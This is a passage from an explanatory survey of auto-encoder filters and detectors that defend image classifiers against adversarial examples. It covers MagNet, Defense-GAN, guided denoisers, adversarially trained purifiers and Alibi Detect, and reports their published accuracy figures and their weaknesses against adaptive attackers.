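Real images come fairly close to this setting. Melamed and colleagues found that 153 of the 784 directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST, and 216 of 3,072 do in CIFAR-10. They also showed that starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones makes the network less sensitive in the unused directions. An operator who can retrain the classifier may therefore get some of the filter's benefit without adding one.

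### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), Stutz, Hein and Schiele built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, to find out which kind of change attackers make in practice. It contained the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which a program shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest picture the program could have produced, which was almost always the original. The attacks had therefore almost always moved the picture off the manifold nearly at right angles, like the change (0, 0, −0.3). Handwritten characters gave the same result, although they had to approximate that manifold from neighbouring images.

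This is encouraging for filtering, but the search on the font dataset kept the letter and font fixed at their true values, and a deployed filter doesn't know the letter. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar pattern inside CLIP, a model that links images to text, where attacks shift the model's internal representation towards directions that are rare for clean images.

Stutz and colleagues then looked for attacks that stay on the manifold. They trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class, took the code z of a picture, and searched for a small change ζ to the code that maximised the classifier's error on the decoded picture D(z + ζ). Because each decoder had learned only one class, the decoded picture should still belong to that class. The successful changes looked like natural variation, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. They were harder to find than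 ordinary adversarial examples and usually changed the pixels more, as we would expect from the three-number example. The decoders were imperfect, so some of the pictures were not strictly on the manifold, and most of the decoded faces were not very realistic.

Defense-GAN filters each input by replacing it with a nearby picture from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes MNIST pictures that the generator could produce and that closely resembled a real digit, but that the classifier got wrong. A perfect projection onto the generator's manifold would leave such pictures unchanged. Defense-GAN's projection is imperfect and disturbed them. This gave some protection, since a second attack designed to account for the imperfection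 succeeded only 45% of the time.

Whether the point (−0.1, 0, 0) in the earlier example is an adversarial example depends on its true class. If the true class is the sign of x₁, the classifier is right and the attacker has only turned a positive input into a negative one. If inputs are truly positive whenever x₁ > −0.5, the classifier is wrong, and it would make the same mistake on an honest user's input at that point. Stutz and colleagues count only the second case as adversarial, and they conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors. In their experiments, more training data made on-manifold attacks less successful but barely affected ordinary attacks. Fixing on-manifold errors requires a better classifier, and adding a filter leaves the classifier unchanged.

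In *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, Yang, Xu and colleagues derived conditions for purification to succeed. Suppose a person would still read a picture correctly after any change of size up to τ, and the auto-encoder rebuilds the clean picture with an error κ smaller than τ. Suppose also that the classifier, which reads the auto-encoder's code, always gives the label a person would give to the decoded picture. Then any attack of size up to (τ − κ)/2 that fools the classifier must produce a reconstruction error above (τ + κ)/2. Otherwise the rebuilt picture would lie within τ of the clean one, and both a person and the classifier would label it correctly. A purifier can therefore look for a small correction that brings the reconstruction error back to κ.

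The condition on the classifier is very demanding because it amounts to assuming no on-manifold errors. Yang and colleagues approximate it by training the classifier and the auto-encoder together, but an operator who must not change the deployed model can't do this.

### Abnormal inputs that an auto-encoder rebuilds well

A detector like MagNet's, which rejects inputs whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, works only if the auto-encoder reconstructs abnormal inputs poorly. In the three-number example, the reconstruction error is |x₃|, so the point (1000, 0, 0) has an error of zero even though it may be far from every natural input.

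*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that linear auto-encoders perfectly reconstruct some points at any distance from the training data. Many non-linear networks can behave similarly. They usually use ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, no more ReLUs switch on or off, so the network can become linear there and continue to reconstruct inputs well farther out.

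Bouman and Heskes also tested an auto-encoder trained on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of two numbers. They scanned the possible codes for areas of low error and decoded a low-error code that lay outside the training data. The picture shared some features with the digits but did not look like any of them. Its reconstruction loss was 0.014, while the lowest loss on any training image was 8.47. Any threshold low enough to reject this picture would also have rejected every training image.

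The gap is partly due to the tiny code, which made the auto-encoder rebuild even genuine digits badly. The fault appeared only in some runs, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. Sometimes the low-error regions disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. An operator may therefore test a detector, find nothing wrong and still have a faulty one. Bouman and Heskes suggest deliberately searching for such inputs before relying on the detector, using the same gradient methods as an attacker.

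Fooling a protected classifier is harder than only avoiding detection, because the attacker's image must also produce a wrong label. But reconstruction error is the output of a neural network, and small changes to the input can control it. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) examines detectors that label an image as AI-generated when an image generator's auto-encoder rebuilds it unusually well. The auto-encoder is effectively the classifier in these systems, and the attacker tries to make it rebuild a fake image badly.

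### When the filter enlarges the change

The projection in the three-number example can shrink a change or leave it alone, but it cannot enlarge it. An auto-encoder trained only on clean data need not have this property. Consider the family of filters

A(x) = (x₁ + c·x₃, x₂, 0).

Every auto-encoder that maps (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₁ + cx₃, x₂, 0) rebuilds natural inputs perfectly, because x₃ is zero for those inputs, so the training loss does not favour c = 0. With c = 2, the filter turns a change of (0, 0, −0.6) into (−1.2, 0, 0), which is twice as large and lies within the plane of natural inputs. The smallest successful attack has size 1/√(1 + c²), which is 1 for c = 0 and 0.45 for c = 2. At c = 4 the filter gives no protection, and at c = 5 an attacker needs a change of only 0.20, less than without a filter. Denoising training with independent noise on each coordinate would push c towards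 zero, since any other value copies noise from x₃ into x₁.

Carlini and Wagner observed this kind of enlargement in APE-GAN, a filter similar to MagNet that uses a generative adversarial network instead of an auto-encoder. APE-GAN was trained to turn adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method back into clean images. Carlini and Wagner attacked the filter and classifier together and succeeded every time. The filter raised the average change they needed from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

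Carlini and Wagner then measured how far the adversarial examples were from the original images. The average distance was 4.3 before filtering and 5.8 after. Filtering also made faint lines introduced by the attack more pronounced. Carlini and Wagner do not say which images the two averages cover, and both averages are well above the attack sizes they report for either dataset. The increase in distance is therefore more certain than its size.

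*Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Ramanaik, 2025) explains that an auto-encoder's compressed codes can make its reconstruction extremely sensitive to small input changes in certain directions. Standard attacks may miss those directions because the gradient almost vanishes as it passes back through some layers, so earlier tests may have made auto-encoders look more stable than they are. Ramanaik's method restores the gradient and finds changes of the same size that do considerably more damage.

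Even a filter that works may not recover the original picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which maps how various purifiers respond to small changes, suggests that they mostly smooth a change or redirect it and seldom reverse it. This stops the attack if the redirected change no longer affects the classifier, but an adaptive attacker can look for a change that still affects the classifier after being redirected.

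### Patches, worn objects and changed meanings

Some malicious inputs contain no noise to remove. Suppose an attacker wears patterned glasses to fool a face recogniser. The camera takes an undistorted photograph of a person in glasses, and an auto-encoder trained on faces should rebuild glasses well. It might blur a detailed pattern, but the attacker can choose one with broad shapes and strong edges. A sticker on a road sign poses the same problem, and it may also cover part of the sign, so the filter would have to guess what is underneath.

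*The Platonic Defense* (2026) shows that a low reconstruction error can do little against a visible patch. In its experiment, an attacker had built a backdoor into an image encoder by tampering with its training, so that a patch of 50 by 50 pixels triggered a chosen answer. The defense adjusted the encoder's output for each patched image until the reconstruction error fell, as measured by a decoder trained on 100,000 clean photographs. Strong adjustments stopped the attacker's chosen answer from appearing, but they also reduced accuracy on clean images. They never recovered the correct class for more than 0.20% of the patched images. The correct class might be easier to recover when a patch targets an untampered model, so this is only indirect evidence about evasion.

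An attacker who is allowed to submit any picture might not need to alter one. A classifier with 90% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs misclassifies 10% of them, and the attacker can collect those. If a filter lowers clean accuracy, the attacker has more misclassified photographs to choose from.

A change can also alter what the input shows. If someone closes the lower loop of a handwritten 5, the picture shows a 6, and a classifier that labels it a 6 is correct. No input filter should undo this, because the same picture could have come from an honest user who wrote a 6. If the 5 was an amount on a cheque, the bank would have to catch the fraud by other means, such as comparing the amount with another record.

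The reverse case is an input that has lost its meaning but keeps its label. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reversed versions of the fast gradient sign method to make images that differ greatly from the original but get the same answer from the model. They found that such images are spread widely through the space of possible inputs. A filter that only repairs its input could make matters worse by hiding from the user that the input was meaningless. In the three-number example, it turns the nonsensical point (1, 0, 50) into the ordinary point (1, 0, 0), and the classifier returns a normal answer. A detector would reject the original point because its reconstruction error is 50.

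### What a narrow bottleneck costs

A narrower bottleneck lets through less of the attacker's change, but also less genuine detail. Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2018), in *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, measured this trade-off on MNIST with codes of 20 to 331 numbers. They trained the classifier directly on the codes, and the attacker did not know about the filter. Against one-step attacks of limited L2 size, accuracy averaged over a range of attack strengths was 28% without a filter, 69% with a 20-number code and 77% with an 80-number code. In another test, codes of more than 80 numbers let through too much noise, and codes of fewer than 40 lost useful features.

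Sahay and colleagues also tried a cascade, in which a denoising auto-encoder cleans the picture and a second auto-encoder compresses it. Against the fast gradient sign method, denoising alone gave 95.6% accuracy and the best cascade gave 96.3%. These figures fell to 78.4% and 79.9% when the attacker built the examples on a network with a different design from the classifier's, even though that attacker knew less and should have been easier to stop. This probably happened because the denoising auto-encoder had been trained on fast gradient sign examples made with the classifier's own design, so the less informed attacker's changes differed more from those in its training data.

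*Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression* (Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal, 2021) repeated the comparison on harder images and included adaptive attacks. It also added a "hidden layer" version, in which the classifier takes the denoising auto-encoder's code as its input. The last two columns of the table give accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Filter | MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, clean | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacker unaware of filter | CIFAR-10, adaptive attacker |
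|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 91.1% | 90.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Denoising | 98.2% | 83.6% | 88.6% | 87.8% | 7.4% |
| Compression | 96.7% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 8.9% |
| Cascade | 96.5% | 86.1% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 9.0% |
| Hidden layer | 96.6% | 87.2% | 83.3% | 82.8% | 9.8% |

Compressing MNIST digits almost tenfold, from 784 numbers to 81, lowered accuracy on clean images by two percentage points, while compressing CIFAR-10 photographs only fourfold lowered it by about 5.8 points.

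Whether a filter is worth using depends on how common attacks are and what the attackers know. If all errors count equally, the compression filter on CIFAR-10 reduces total errors once attackers who are unaware of it send more than about 7% of the images. For the denoising filter, the threshold is about 2%. Against adaptive attackers, both filters reduce total errors only when attacks make up well over half of all traffic. An error caused by an attacker may do far more harm than an ordinary one, which would lower all these thresholds.

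The filters worked better when the adaptive attacker used projected gradient descent with a tight limit on the size of the change. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 55% to 62%, compared with 39% without a filter. This resembles the three-number example, in which the filter stops small changes but not a larger one.

Mahfuz and colleagues proposed choosing at random among the four filters and no filter. When an attacker targeted all five options at once on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, average accuracy was about 80% under Carlini and Wagner's attack but only 28% under DeepFool.

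On Fashion-MNIST, the denoising filter damaged clean images more than the compression filter did, although both auto-encoders compress each picture to 81 numbers. This is possibly because Mahfuz and colleagues retrained the classifier for compressed inputs but gave the denoised pictures to the original classifier. *Code-Bridged Classifier (CBC)* (Behnia, Mirzaeian and colleagues, 2020) explains how an auto-encoder's reconstruction error can shift even an unattacked picture slightly, enough to move it across a boundary between classes. In that paper's tests, a denoising auto-encoder and classifier trained separately did very poorly on clean images, and retraining the classifier on filtered pictures largely solved the problem.

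Behnia and colleagues went further, removing the decoder and having a smaller classifier read the code directly. This avoided the decoder's errors and cut the computation on CIFAR-10 to about a third of what the original classifier needed. But both remedies require changing the protected model, which removes the main convenience of a separate filter. U-Net connections, which carry fine detail around the bottleneck, can reduce blur without retraining the classifier.

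For MNIST, Yang and colleagues assume that a person can still read a digit correctly when every pixel changes by up to a third of the brightness range. If κ is the largest error in any single pixel, one badly blurred pixel at the edge of a stroke can push κ above that limit, and their guarantee no longer applies.

### Do auto-encoders learn robust features?

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, defend auto-encoders on different grounds. They suggest that because an auto-encoder learns without class labels, the features it uses are less sensitive to attacks, which exploit features related to the classes. This would apply whether or not the auto-encoder was trained to remove noise. If they are right, even a plain auto-encoder should help against an attacker who knows everything about it.

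In one test, the attacks were computed through the auto-encoder and classifier together. On MNIST, accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 31% to 71% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 20 brightness levels out of 255, but only from 0% to 2.5% with 80 levels. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 2.6% to 5.1% for changes of up to 5 levels and from 0.2% to 0.6% for 10 levels. The CIFAR-10 result at 5 levels supports a small effect, but the attack still succeeds about 95% of the time.

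The gains were much larger when the attacker used substitute models, in one case from 18% to 45% on CIFAR-10. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the auto-encoder does more than hide the gradient, because defences that only hide gradients often fail against such attacks. The argument is reasonable, but it gives little assurance against an attacker who can obtain or imitate the filter. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that smaller gradients may have contributed to the white-box results on MNIST.

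In a more direct test, the classifier and the auto-encoder shared an encoder, and the reconstruction loss had an adjustable weight. On MNIST with changes of 20 levels, accuracy under attack rose from 29% with no reconstruction loss to 40% at the best weight. With changes of 50 levels, it stayed below 1%. Learning to reconstruct therefore made the features somewhat more robust to small changes, at least on digits. On CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues placed an auto-encoder before a classifier already trained on adversarial examples, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell.

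Choosing better features may help an unchanged classifier only up to a point. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) reports experiments that projected images onto selected directions and measured how well networks could still classify them. The directions in which a network's output curved most sharply largely determined its decisions, including correct ones on new images. The paper argues that the network is also vulnerable to attack along these directions. A filter that blocked these directions would therefore remove much of what the classifier needs to recognise the image.

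## Auto-encoders trained with the classifier's own responses

MagNet's auto-encoders were trained only on clean images, independently of the classifier they would protect. Later filters use the classifier during training. Its parameters stay fixed, but its responses to the reconstructed images show which reconstruction errors matter. The motivation for this approach comes from a 2014 experiment, three years before MagNet.

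### An early success and its side effect

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) tried several ways of repairing adversarial examples of MNIST digits. Their attack fooled each of four small classifiers more than 99% of the time. Blurring the pictures helped a little. On a convolutional network, it cut the error rate on attacked digits from 100% to 44% but raised the error rate on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%.

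Gu and Rigazio trained an auto-encoder with a code of 128 numbers to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and to leave clean digits unchanged. The error rate on new attacked digits fell to between 2.2% and 2.7% when the training attacks were generated from the same classifier as the new ones, and to at most 9.2% when they were generated from a different classifier. Even a denoising auto-encoder trained on digits with only random noise added reduced the error rate to between 4.9% and 11.5%.

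Gu and Rigazio then attacked the auto-encoder and the classifier as one network. This attack also worked, with smaller changes than before. The average distortion (a measure of the change per pixel) fell from 0.095 to 0.038 for the convolutional network and by between 41% and 56% for the other three classifiers. These figures are approximate, because the attack used one setting for all the digits instead of searching for the smallest change to each, but the drop is large in all four cases. Although the filter removed nearly all the attacks it had been built for, it made the system easier to fool for anyone who knew about it.

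They reasoned that the auto-encoder had blind spots of its own because it had been trained without any information about the classification task, and they concluded that the whole chain should be trained together. They then trained a new classifier with a penalty on how strongly each layer responds to small changes. This raised the distortion an attacker needed by 8% to 27%, but an operator who cannot change the deployed model cannot use this method.

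### How a small leftover error grows

Let r = A(x + δ) − x be the error that remains after filtering. As long as r is small, each layer of the classifier in effect multiplies it by a matrix of derivatives, so after k layers the difference is about

Jₖ · … · J₂ · J₁ · r.

If every layer lengthens the error by 20%, twenty layers make it about 38 times as long. Random noise rarely grows this much, because it spreads over many directions and the layers stretch only a few of them strongly. An attacker chooses δ to lie in those few directions. If a filter shrinks δ without changing its direction, the classifier enlarges the remaining error again.

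Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured this growth in Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet, which is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At each layer k they compared the classifier's internal response to an altered picture x′ with its response to the clean picture x:

Eₖ = ‖fₖ(x′) − fₖ(x)‖ / ‖fₖ(x)‖.

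They averaged Eₖ over 30 adversarial images. A denoiser trained to minimise pixel errors removed much of the noise at the input. By the top layer, however, the remaining difference was close to that of the unfiltered adversarial images and much larger than the difference caused by random noise.

### The guided denoiser

Liao and colleagues first had to deal with blur. An ordinary denoising auto-encoder sends the whole picture through its bottleneck, and on ImageNet this cut accuracy on clean photographs from 76.7% to 58.3%. They replaced it with a U-Net. Like any convolutional auto-encoder, a U-Net has an encoder that shrinks the picture in stages and a decoder that enlarges it again in matching stages. It also has lateral connections that carry the output of each encoder stage directly to the decoder stage of the same resolution, so fine detail can bypass the bottleneck.

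Their network also estimates the noise instead of the picture. If x* is the submitted picture and n(x*) is the network's estimate of the noise in it, the filter passes on

x̂ = x* − n(x*).

An estimate of zero leaves the picture unchanged. With this design, accuracy on clean photographs was 75.3%. However, the bottleneck no longer forces the network to discard anything, so what the network removes depends entirely on its training.

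The second change was to the loss. A pixel loss measures ‖x̂ − x‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between the denoised and the clean picture. The guided denoiser instead minimises

L = ‖fₖ(x̂) − fₖ(x)‖₁,

the difference between the classifier's responses to the two pictures at layer k. Liao and colleagues tried the last convolutional layer, which holds the features the classifier bases its decision on, and the logits. Neither version needs class labels. A third version does, because it uses the classifier's error on the correct label as the loss. In that case too, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* explains, training adjusts only the denoiser, and the guiding classifier stays fixed.

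In the three-number example from the previous section, the classifier's score was x₁ + 4x₃. If the leftover error is r = (r₁, r₂, r₃), the guided loss is |r₁ + 4r₃|. As intended, an error in x₃ counts four times as much as the same error in x₁, and an error in x₂ has no effect. But the large error (4, 0, −1) also gives a loss of zero, because its two nonzero parts cancel in the score.

The real denoiser behaved similarly. The version trained on logits left more pixel noise in the picture than the attacker had added. Liao and colleagues found that its estimate of the attacker's noise correlated strongly with the real noise but was too large, and that it made other changes that happened to help the classifier. They call it an "anti-adversarial transformer" that makes the picture easier to classify but does not necessarily clean it.

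They trained the denoisers on 30,000 photographs, each attacked in seven ways, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives the accuracy of Inception v3 behind each filter. Some of the test attacks used Inception v3 itself, alone or together with other models, and the others used Inception v4, which was not used in training.

| Filter | Clean | Inception v3 attacks, 4 levels | Inception v3 attacks, 16 levels | Inception v4 attacks, 4 levels | Inception v4 attacks, 16 levels |
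|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Auto-encoder, pixel loss | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% | 55.9% | 48.8% |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| U-Net, feature loss | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| U-Net, logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| U-Net, label loss | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

The two rows with a pixel loss show that pixel error can be a poor guide to accuracy. Against the stronger Inception v3 attacks, the U-Net cut the average pixel error from 0.044 to 0.016, but accuracy fell slightly. The ordinary auto-encoder more than doubled the accuracy, although it reduced the error only to 0.036. Changing only the U-Net's loss from pixels to logits raised accuracy from 13.8% to 69.2%.

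In the last row, the denoiser trained on labels was, oddly, more accurate on weakly attacked photographs than on clean ones. The pattern an attack adds depends on the class it is pushing the picture away from, so the denoiser may have learned to identify the correct class from that pattern. That would help only against attacks like those in its training set.

Liao and colleagues used filters of this kind to win the 107-team defence competition held with the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. They entered four classifiers, each behind its own feature-guided denoiser, and averaged the classifiers' logits. The organisers ran every submitted defence against 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks, on 5,000 images the teams had not seen. The winning entry had a normalised score of 0.953, compared with 0.924 for the runner-up, and was the fastest of the top five. At least two of its classifiers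 had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), so the result can't be credited to the denoisers alone. The attacks also came from other contestants, who had to prepare for many defences rather than this one in particular.

### The white-box test

In a footnote, Liao and colleagues concede that their "white-box" attacks were what other researchers call oblivious, meaning that the attacker had the classifier but did not know about the denoiser. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) used the published code and parameters to test an attacker who knew about both. They applied unmodified projected gradient descent to the denoiser and classifier together. With changes of at most four brightness levels, a quarter of the maximum in the original tests, accuracy fell to 0%. When they chose the wrong label in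 advance, the attack produced it every time.

The denoiser's training set was fixed in advance and contained only attacks on classifiers without a filter. Attacks on the denoiser and classifier together change the input differently, and the loss never penalised the denoiser for mishandling those changes.

Liao and colleagues argued that defences against black-box attacks are more desirable, since an attacker in practice is less likely to have the model. Athalye and Carlini reply that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place, and that even an attacker without the parameters is normally assumed to know which defence is running. In their experience, schemes that fail white-box tests also tend to fail weaker ones. Carlini and Wagner, for example, broke MagNet without its parameters. Nobody in these two papers tried the equivalent attack on the guided denoiser, so how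 well it resists attack is less certain when its parameters are secret than when they are known.

### Training against attacks on the whole chain

The obvious repair is to generate the training attacks against the filter and classifier together, and to keep regenerating them as the filter changes. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, did this with a fixed classifier f. Their auto-encoder A minimises the average over the training set of

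max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(f(A(x + δ)), l) + λ · D(A(x), x),

where J measures the classifier's error on the correct label l. At each step, the procedure runs projected gradient descent through the current A and f to find a damaging δ for each picture. It then adjusts A so that f labels the attacked pictures correctly. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps clean pictures recognisable by penalising the difference D between x and its rebuilt version. Li and colleagues set λ to 0 on MNIST, where they did not need this term, and to 1 on CIFAR-10, where they also used a U-Net to avoid blur.

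The table gives accuracy when the attacker knows everything about the filter. The last column is for an adversarially trained classifier with no filter. On MNIST, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign method could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255.

| Data and attack | No filter | Guided denoiser | Defense-GAN | Adversarially trained filter | Adversarially trained classifier |
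|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.6% | 98.3% | 92.2% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 41.1% | 57.1% | 87.8% | 96.9% | 98.0% |
| MNIST, projected gradient descent | 1.6% | 1.3% | 44.0% | 94.8% | 97.2% |
| MNIST, Carlini and Wagner | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.5% | 82.7% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 89.2% | 83.3% | – | 63.5% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 22.6% | 18.1% | – | 50.8% | 52.1% |
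| CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent | 10.4% | 9.7% | – | 43.6% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.2% | 0.0% |

This improves on the guided denoiser on MNIST, but digits may be a special case. Most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a filter that pushes each pixel to the nearer extreme removes most changes of up to 0.3. This doesn't work for photographs, where many pixels have intermediate values.

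The 82.7% also needs some caution, because Li and colleagues state no limit on how much Carlini and Wagner's attack can change an image. With no limit, an attacker could turn a 7 into a 1, so an attack that still fails four times out of five has probably got stuck in its search.

On CIFAR-10, the filter lowers accuracy on clean photographs by 25.7 points and raises it under projected gradient descent by 33.2 points. If all errors count equally, it reduces total errors only when more than about 44% of inputs are attacks. The test attack was also the one used in training. It seems to have been fairly mild, because it left the unfiltered classifier with 10.4% accuracy, while in tests by Kim and colleagues the same kind of attack, limited to five brightness levels, left a different unfiltered classifier with 2.6%.

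Adversarial training of the classifier gave better results than the filter in nearly every row. The filter's advantage is reuse. Li and colleagues estimate that adversarial training adds 10 to 30 times the computation of normal training, and an operator has to repeat it for every classifier. A filter that also protected classifiers it was not trained with would need training only once.

### Protecting classifiers the filter was not trained with

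Li and colleagues tested this on MNIST by moving a filter trained with one convolutional network to four other classifiers and running white-box attacks on each new combination. With the three classifiers that were also convolutional, accuracy under projected gradient descent was between 88% and 91%, compared with 94.8% for the original pair. With the fourth, which had no convolutional layers, it was 71.8%, and accuracy on clean digits was only 79.7%.

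Training the filter with three classifiers at once raised accuracy with the non-convolutional network, which was still not among the three, to 95.0% on clean digits and 85.4% under attack. A filter that has to work with several classifiers can rely less on the quirks of any one of them. Li and colleagues left the same experiment on CIFAR-10 to future work, so the evidence for a reusable filter that resists informed attackers comes only from digits.

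The guided denoiser had transferred well on much harder images, but only against attackers who didn't know about it. Liao and colleagues put a denoiser trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet, a classifier with a different design. Against the stronger Inception v3 attacks, the ResNet's accuracy was 38.4% without a filter, 71.7% with that denoiser and 72.9% with a denoiser trained for the ResNet. They also trained a denoiser on 750 ImageNet classes and tested it on attacked pictures from the other 250. Accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 15.3% without a filter. A denoiser can evidently learn features of common attacks that aren't specific to one classifier or class. Athalye and Carlini's result suggests that what it learns does not extend to attacks designed with knowledge of the denoiser.

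### Alibi Detect: matching predictions

Alibi Detect is an open-source library from the software company Seldon for detecting unusual or malicious inputs to deployed models. Its adversarial detector implements the method from *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (Vacanti and Van Looveren, 2020). Like MagNet, the method needs no adversarial examples for training and leaves the classifier unchanged.

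The method measures the disagreement between two lists of confidence scores P and Q by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ).

It is zero when the lists are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to the classes that P favours. The auto-encoder A learns by minimising the average over clean training inputs of

S(x) = D(f(x) ‖ f(A(x))).

The rebuilt input therefore has to produce the same prediction as the original but does not have to resemble it. Once deployed, the filter computes S(x) for each request. If S(x) is below a threshold, the user receives the ordinary prediction f(x). If it is above, the system flags the input as adversarial and can return f(A(x)) as a corrected prediction.

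If the classifier gives a clean picture scores of (0.98, 0.02) and its rebuilt version scores of (0.95, 0.05), S is about 0.01. If an attacked picture also gets (0.98, 0.02) but its rebuilt version gets (0.10, 0.90), S is about 2.2. The system then flags the picture and changes the answer to the second class.

MagNet's divergence detector made a similar comparison, but its auto-encoders were trained to reproduce pixels. Vacanti and Van Looveren consider this a basic flaw because an auto-encoder that reproduces its input accurately will also reproduce the attacker's change. The images rebuilt by their own auto-encoder look like noise to a person. They argue that such an image lies in a different region of the input space, where a change designed to work near x no longer works.

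However, the loss does not reward removing an attack. The auto-encoder could bring S to zero by copying its input. If it matched the classifier's predictions on adversarial examples as well as it does on clean ones, it would reproduce the wrong answers. The method works only if the auto-encoder fails to reproduce them, and its narrow code (10 numbers for MNIST and 40 for CIFAR-10) helps prevent it from doing so.

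The first tests assumed an attacker with a full copy of the classifier and no knowledge of the filter. On MNIST, the filter raised accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack from 0.6% to 99.3%, the same as on clean digits, but an auto-encoder trained on pixels reached 98.9%. The gap between the two auto-encoders was much larger on CIFAR-10. The table gives results for a ResNet with 93.2% accuracy on clean images and a smaller network with 80.2%. The SLIDE attack limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The last column shows results with a second loss term, which also matches the classifier's responses at a hidden layer.

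| Classifier and attack | No filter | Pixel loss | Prediction loss | Prediction and hidden-layer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Carlini and Wagner | 0.0% | 16.5% | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| ResNet, SLIDE | 0.0% | 16.6% | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| Small network, Carlini and Wagner | 0.0% | 60.2% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Small network, SLIDE | 2.1% | 61.4% | 77.0% | 78.6% |

The comparison probably makes the new loss look better than it is. With the pixel loss, the ResNet's accuracy was about 16% regardless of the attack, which suggests that compressing a photograph into 40 numbers had blurred it beyond recognition. MagNet avoided this by barely compressing photographs. The table does show that a very narrow auto-encoder can keep most of the information a classifier needs if the classifier's predictions guide its training.

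The score S separated attacked images from clean ones well. Vacanti and Van Looveren report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.999 on MNIST and 0.93 on CIFAR-10 under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 0.89 on CIFAR-10 under SLIDE.

Seldon's documentation page for the tool, *Adversarial Auto-Encoder*, describes how to set it up. The operator supplies the classifier and a batch of ordinary inputs, and the library sets the threshold so that a chosen percentage of the batch falls below it. The example uses 95% even for a batch with no attacks, on the grounds that the classifier may have misclassified some of the inputs. At that setting, about 50,000 of every million ordinary requests would raise a flag. This is far more than MagNet's detectors allowed, but a user whose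 request is flagged still receives an answer, so a false alarm does harm only if the classifier misclassifies the rebuilt input. Each request takes two runs of the classifier and one of the auto-encoder.

When Vacanti and Van Looveren ran white-box attacks on the auto-encoder and classifier together, the accuracy of the corrected predictions, f(A(x)), fell to almost 0% on all three datasets they used. In the method's favour, they point out that the altered images hardly affected the classifier on its own, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 90%, and that the score still detected many of the attacks. Its AUC was above 0.97 on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it was 0.77 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.73 for SLIDE.

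Both points look weaker when we consider how the deployed system handles such an image. The classifier labels the submitted image correctly and the rebuilt one incorrectly, so S tends to be high because the two predictions conflict. If S exceeds the threshold, the system discards the correct answer and returns the wrong one. Detection therefore helps the attacker unless the operator rejects flagged inputs instead of correcting them.

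The attack was also not designed to keep the score S low. It made f(A(x)) wrong but left f(x) mostly right, and S measures the disagreement between the two. An adaptive attacker would look for a change that makes both predictions wrong in the same way, which would keep S low and let the wrong answer through unflagged. Vacanti and Van Looveren did not test this, so their white-box AUC figures are best read as upper limits on the detector's performance against an informed attacker.

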